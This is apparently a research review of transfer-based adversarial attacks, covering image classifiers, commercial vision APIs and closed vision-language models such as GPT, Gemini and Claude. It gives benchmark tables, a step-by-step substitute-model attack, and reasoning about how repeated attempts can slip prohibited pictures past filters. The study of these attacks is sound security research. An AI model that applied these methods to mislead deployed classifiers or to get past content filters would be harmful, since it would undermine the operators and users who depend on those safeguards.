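Using several surrogates also raised success rates. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together, the average success rate on the nine remaining models was 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. MEF reached 69.7% on the same nine models with only one surrogate. Wang and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight of each surrogate works better than treating them equally, but their results give little support for this. The plain ensemble averaged 66.8% over all 13 models, while four more elaborate combinations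 of the same surrogates averaged between 59.7% and 67.1%.

The ranking doesn't show which attack uses computation most efficiently. All the iterative attacks took ten steps, but some computed many gradients per step. VT normally computes about 20. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this cost, but their tables don't include it. Unequal computation may also explain why Admix beat DI here, by 56.6% to 49.6%, but lost to it when Zhao and colleagues gave both the same number of copies.

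### Newer attacks that did no better

Many later attacks did not improve on earlier ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after VT, ten had a lower average than VT. Some of these need much less computation than VT, so they can still be useful. AI-FGTM is harder to justify, because it computes one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does, but averaged 36.3%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

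Other attacks add a new idea to MI-FGSM but do no better. Fuzziness-tuned, a 2023 attack that rescales the surrogate's outputs, averaged 36.5%. ANA, a 2025 attack that trains an extra network to focus the surrogate on important parts of the image, averaged 38.2%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which sometimes left out strong competitors or compared their attack with a different kind. The default settings may also work poorly for some attacks on these models.

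### Reaching a chosen label

Targeted attacks have improved greatly since 2016, when examples built on one large network made another network output the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. The table shows how often four of these attacks produced the chosen label using examples built on ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Average, all 13 | Average, other 12 |
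|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 56.6% | 53.0% |

SU makes both the whole image and a small patch of it resemble the chosen class. CFM mixes the internal features of ordinary images into the surrogate's computation. Everywhere fills the image with many small regions that each resemble the chosen class. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best attack of its kind, but in their own table L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, ties with it on two models and beats it on the rest.

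Including the surrogate models in these averages distorts them even more. A plain targeted attack crafted on four surrogates together had an average success rate of 26.2% across all 13 models, but it succeeded on at most 0.9% of images for each of the nine models it hadn't used.

Most targeted attacks almost never fooled the adversarially trained model. OPS has a listed success rate of 45.2% on that model and 36% to 70% on the other defenses, but only 13% to 34% on the ordinary models other than the surrogate. It would be strange for every defense to be easier to fool than all of these ordinary models, and the defense figures look more like untargeted success rates, so they may be a mistake.

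### Ordinary errors counted as successes

The untargeted success rates on the adversarially trained model are also misleading. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including any the model would have given without an attack. By this measure, BIM had a higher success rate on the adversarially trained model (39.7%) than on undefended VGG-16 (36.5%).

This is probably because the adversarially trained model makes many mistakes on unmodified images. The tables don't list its error rate on those images, but the success rates of the weakest attacks give a rough idea of it. FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM all had success rates within a percentage point of 40%, and the lowest rate for any untargeted attack was 38.4%. Targeted success rates, which ordinary errors rarely affect, were close to zero.

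Zhao and colleagues used a different adversarially trained model and reported that it misclassified 22.2% of the unmodified images. The table shows its error rate on adversarial examples built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Error rate | Change from ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – |
| PGD | 22.1% | −0.1 points |
| MI-FGSM | 22.6% | +0.4 points |
| DI | 22.9% | +0.7 points |
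| CDA, a generator | 26.0% | +3.8 points |
| RFA, a robust surrogate | 62.0% | +39.8 points |

PGD's 22.1% "success rate" here consists entirely of errors the model makes without an attack. Only RFA, which runs PGD on an adversarially trained surrogate, increased the error substantially.

If the ordinary error rate of the model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark is about 39%, MI-FGSM added less than two percentage points, MEF about nine and OPS about 22. DRA, which retrains the surrogate before the attack, added the most, about 32 points. The defense that classifies noisy copies shows a similar pattern, with error rates of 26% to 28% under FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM. Ordinary errors on these two models probably add about five points to every attack's average over the 13 models.

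Success also depends on whether the attack resembles the perturbations that the defense was built to remove. Zhao and colleagues tested two defenses that clean the image before classification. NRP is a network trained to remove smooth, image-like perturbations, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model to remove fine noise. PGD, whose perturbations look like fine noise, succeeded on 78.9% of images with NRP and 13.1% with DiffPure. For CDA, whose perturbations form larger patterns, the rates were 3.9% and 62.0%. A benchmark that included only one of these attacks would therefore misidentify which defense works better against the other.

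### Robust surrogates

RFA's result suggests that attackers should choose a surrogate trained similarly to the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested this with nine attacks and 181 models, and all the defended models came from RobustBench. Its budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet were smaller than those in the other transfer benchmarks. The table gives average error rates under VNI-FGSM, which combines momentum with VT. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

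| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

On both datasets, the attack was more effective when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred to other defended models.

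Earlier benchmarks had mostly used undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much this understated the danger to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate, OPS, raised the defended targets' average error by 4.61 points. The best attack with any surrogate, VNI-FGSM with a defended one, raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15.

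These ratios compare the error that the attacks added, not the total error or the success rate. The total error on CIFAR-10 rose by a factor of 1.7, from 16.9% to 29.5%. The ImageNet ratio comes from a model of the contest between attacker and defender in which the defender sometimes deploys an undefended network so that the attacker can't predict which network it will face. In that model, the expected error rose only from 32.0% to 36.2%.

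Still, 17 points is a lot for an attacker with no access to the target. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel analyzed lost an average of 34 points under white-box AutoAttack at the same budget. The two sets of models aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that an attacker with a well-chosen surrogate can do about half as much damage as one with direct access to the weights.

The best surrogate depends on the target, so an attacker benefits from knowing whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that disclosing this to an attacker who can choose among all nine attacks lowers the target's accuracy by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. This harm is very small, though they present it as evidence that transparency can harm security.

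In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that attacks made on robust surrogates transferred better to both kinds of target. They used a momentum-based attack with a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, and surrogates of four network designs, with an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

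| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The adversarially trained targets classify only about 65% of unmodified images correctly. Adversarial examples built on ordinary surrogates lower that accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and those built on robust surrogates lower it by about 52.

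The two studies have similar results for defended targets but different results for ordinary ones, and a likely reason is the perturbation budget. Adversarial training makes a network resist small perturbations, so an attack on a robust surrogate with a small budget may find few perturbations that would harm any model. Fenaux and colleagues used RobustBench's budgets, which the benchmark's defended models are built to withstand. Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations eight times as large as those in their adversarial training. Perturbations that large can change features that both robust and ordinary networks use.

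Results from the other benchmarks partly fit this explanation. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found that switching PGD from an ordinary to a robust surrogate raised its success rate on a vision transformer from 21.2% to 73.3%, but lowered it slightly on VGG-19. At 8/255, Li and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-50 was a much better surrogate than an ordinary one for BIM. But with their best combination of techniques, the robust surrogate was worse, leaving the targets with 43.0% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary one.

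Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features the networks use. They mapped which pixels most affected the output of one network design. The adversarially trained version responded more to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded more to feather texture and background. They argue that many models share features like the head, body and legs, so attacks on those features transfer widely. A few example images are weak evidence for a general mechanism, and the explanation doesn't account for the opposite result with small perturbations unless perturbation size also matters.

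## Attacks on deployed and multimodal systems, 2016 to 2026

In transfer benchmarks, researchers choose the target model and know which classes it uses, but someone attacking a commercial service may know nothing about its model or training data and may see only the labels it returns.

### A substitute trained on a service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that labels alone can be enough. Their attacker trains a surrogate, which they call a substitute, to imitate the service. Random noise made poor training images, so they generated better ones from a small starting set:

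1. Collect a few typical images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the service and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the images and labels.
4. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label depends on each pixel value. Make a copy with every value shifted by 0.1 in the direction of the derivative's sign, and add it to the set.
5. Repeat from step 2. Each round doubles the number of images.

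The substitute learns from the copies how the service's labels change in the directions where the substitute's output changes most. The attacker then runs FGSM on the trained substitute and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the service. The table gives the error rates of three services on MNIST digits perturbed at ε = 0.3.

| Service | Substitute | Error without attack | Error under attack |
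|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 5.0% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 7.8% | 96.2% |
| Google | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 8% | 88.9% |

The substitute didn't have to be accurate. One whose training started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it.

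Attacks that use a substitute model can also get around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a network of their own on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15. Direct FGSM at ε = 0.3 caused an error rate of 10.1%, while examples built on a substitute caused 38.5%. When they trained the network at ε = 0.3, both rates were below 2%.

The high success rates are weak evidence about the models that these companies built for their own products. The researchers had uploaded the MNIST training images and had each service train a digit classifier on them. Amazon's was a simple logistic regression model. The perturbations were also large, at about 76/255. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers train the Google service used in this test on their own data, whereas Google Cloud Vision is already trained on large amounts of Google's data.

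### Commercial image recognition

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested four pre-trained services with adversarial examples made from 200 ImageNet photographs. The examples were generated using nine attacks and surrogate models trained on only ten classes. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or 25.5/255, which left faint, sometimes visible noise.

Measuring success was difficult because these services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's, so a service might call a baseball "sports". The researchers matched the labels by hand and counted an error when no sufficiently confident label fitted the original class. They also recorded how often a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

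| Service | Error rate, average over attacks | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Error rate, selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because a service may return both the right label and the wrong one. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these figures, partly because they set a different confidence threshold for each pair of services.

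The averages are far below the rates in Papernot and colleagues' test, and they may include errors the services would have made without an attack. FGSM did better than most other attacks. With ResNet surrogates, the error rate under FGSM was about seven percentage points higher than under PGD and 12 points higher than under C&W. C&W stopped as soon as it fooled the surrogate, so its perturbations were small.

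The last column shows results for an attack that uses no gradients. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1, making up to 1,000 attempts per image to find a result that fooled the surrogate. This noise did better than the average gradient-based attack on all four services. It has the largest L2 size that the L∞ budget allows, and L2 size correlated strongly with success across all the attacks. Some of the errors may occur only because the services handle strong noise poorly.

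These results are a reason to doubt that attacks transfer to real services at laboratory rates. But the attacks were basic, and newer ones transfer much better between image classifiers. An attacker today might therefore do better than Mao and colleagues' averages, although the services have probably changed too.

### Predicting which example will transfer

An attacker can't tell from an average success rate whether a particular image will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this uncertainty makes transfer attacks much less dangerous than researchers assume. They give the example of someone who wants to pass an airport's face recognition system undetected, for whom even an 80% chance of success may be unacceptable if failure means arrest.

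One study tested how predictable transfer is on 100 target networks trained on CIFAR-10. The targets shared the design, data and training method of the attacker's surrogate, and differed only in their random starting weights. The study used 100 adversarial examples made from each of 100 images. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, and very few fooled all of them.

The researchers repeated the attack with a second surrogate that also differed only in its starting weights. For each pair of matching examples, they checked whether both had the same result on a target. The results agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because many examples fooled no target. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%.

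An adversarial example's success rate on one kind of model also poorly predicted its success rate on another. On MNIST, examples built on a convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 8% of the time and random forests, which combine many decision trees, 74% of the time. Across examples, the two rates had a correlation of only 0.24.

Katzir and Elovici's results suggest that an attacker without the target's weights can improve the odds of transfer, although they conclude that predicting it is "practically impossible" in that setting. Transfer rates varied much less among examples made from the same image than between images, so the attacker could test several images on local models and use those that transfer most often. Mao and colleagues similarly found that images the surrogate already misclassified made better starting points. Katzir and Elovici also tested an attack that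 stayed very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where transfer is least reliable.

The stronger reply is that many attackers can afford to fail. Someone trying to get prohibited pictures past a filter may need only one success. If each attempt had a 6.4% chance, the average for Alibaba, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.064)²⁰ = 73%.

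If attempts were independent, ten attempts at Google's 23.2% success rate would give a 93% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and retrying with the same image helps less than these figures suggest because some images almost never transfer. An attacker who can use any of 20 different images has a much better chance than one who must use a particular photograph. Mao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the low cost of each attempt, and say that companies should take transfer attacks seriously.

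### Whether real attackers use gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give little priority to defenses against adversarial examples.

They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also provided them with about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep learning detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

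Simple methods also did well in competition. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

A deployed model is usually only one part of a larger system. In Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, the first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which attempt failed or why. Retrying is therefore less useful to an attacker, at least against systems like this one. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise observe that researchers often study models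 in isolation, although companies use them within larger systems.

The evidence that attackers don't use gradients is still indirect. The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack strong enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Incident databases may also miss successful attacks because victims don't notice them. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

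### White-box attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. Every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the answer's words is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can run PGD much as they would on a classifier.

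Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two open models on 500 questions about photographs. They attacked only the pictures and measured how many questions each model answered correctly.

| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
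| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The small drops in accuracy probably reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the models. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. People can guess some answers without seeing the picture, but an effective attack should push the model toward wrong ones. Llama's accuracy also rose as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern in 2018 as one of the signs of a failed attack.

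Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA at large budgets, and Fox and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be more robust. This is doubtful, since Llama started at 42.8%, far below the 75.2% Meta reported for the full set of questions. Fox and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own setup.

Stronger attacks had already caused much more damage to open models. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which image changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model. In another study from that year, image perturbations with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255 made a version of LLaVA produce the attacker's chosen output more than 80% of the time.

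### Transfer to closed models

The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so attackers develop perturbations on open models and then use them on the commercial ones. Fox and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers used this approach to disrupt image descriptions by Google's Bard 22% of the time and by OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

Most of the recent tests are targeted. The researchers take two pictures, such as a panda and a dog, and alter the panda picture so that the surrogate model's internal representation of it moves closer to that of the dog picture. They then ask a closed model to describe the altered picture. They score how well the description matches the dog picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and count the attack as successful if the score passes a threshold.

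That threshold can determine whether an attack looks dangerous. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported results for FRA-Attack at a strict threshold of 0.9. In the same month, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported much higher rates for PRAF-Attack. The most recent models appear in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which tested IAU-FOA on 1,000 image pairs per model.

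| Attack | Date | Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack, threshold 0.9 | May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% |
| FRA-Attack, threshold 0.9 | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% |
| FRA-Attack, threshold 0.9 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% |
| PRAF-Attack | May 2026 | Claude 4.6 | 69.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | May 2026 | Claude 4.7 | 76.5% |
| IAU-FOA | October 2026 | Average of three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 66.7% |

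Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions of FRA-Attack's pictures had an average similarity of 0.61, so many of them partly matched the target picture without reaching 0.9. The October study must have used a threshold below 0.9. Its average similarity was 0.542, and if 66.7% of descriptions passed a common threshold, that threshold was at most 0.542 ÷ 0.667, or about 0.81. Because the thresholds differ, the rates in the table can't show which attack is strongest.

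*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered pictures on the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and some of the attacks only partly succeeded. All three models described one altered picture of a panda as a dog. For a bird picture altered to be described as scissors, some descriptions only shifted toward metallic or scissor-like features. This would be enough for an attacker who wants any wrong description, but perhaps not for one who needs the model to report scissors.

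Under the strict threshold, older attacks almost never transferred. M-Attack succeeded on 0.3% of pairs with GPT-5.4, and FOA-Attack on 0.6%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to attacks that overfit to the surrogate because they match only its final layer. But the title of one paper it cites gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Untargeted attacks can be much easier than targeted ones. In one set of results on open models, *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 64.0% for untargeted attacks and 29.5% for targeted ones, though elsewhere it gives the targeted rate on open models as 63.3%. It also reports that an older attack, CoA, transferred poorly, and attributes this to CoA's small surrogate model.

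*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) instead measured attack success by asking models whether pictures matched their captions after both had been altered. The alterations were made using the open model ALBEF as the surrogate, then tested on other models. Three earlier attacks succeeded 50% to 67% of the time on two Qwen2.5-VL models and 90% to 91% of the time on a version of LLaVA. Random guessing would also be wrong half the time, so the lower rates are weak evidence of transfer. Changing the caption may also have made "no" the right answer for some pairs.

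Newer models are not clearly safer. The small versions of GPT-5 resisted these attacks better than the small versions of GPT-4.1, but PRAF-Attack was more effective against Claude 4.7 than against Claude 4.6. On GPT-5.6 Luna, IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best earlier attack in the October comparison. A model that resists existing attacks may be vulnerable to one published a few months later.

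### Why gradients help less with text

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but can't make an equally small change to text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and convert each token into a list of numbers. The gradient shows how to change those numbers, but the changed numbers usually don't match any token.

Suppose a text model represents the word "good" as (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −1), so the loss rises when the first number goes up or the second goes down. Moving to (1.1, 0.1) would help the attacker, but no word has that representation. If the nearest other word is at (1.6, 0.9), the estimated change in the loss is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, a decrease when the attacker wants an increase. This estimate is also unreliable for such a large change. The attacker therefore has to test whole replacement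 words, each of which may visibly change the meaning of the text.

Gradient-based attacks on text tend to be slower and less successful than attacks on images. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which text attacks often failed on language models, while small image perturbations could still control models that also accept images. The researchers attributed the failures to weak attacks and did not conclude that the models were robust. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) found that text attacks transferred far less often to GPT-5 than to GPT-4.1 or open models, and attributed this mainly to separate filters around GPT-5.
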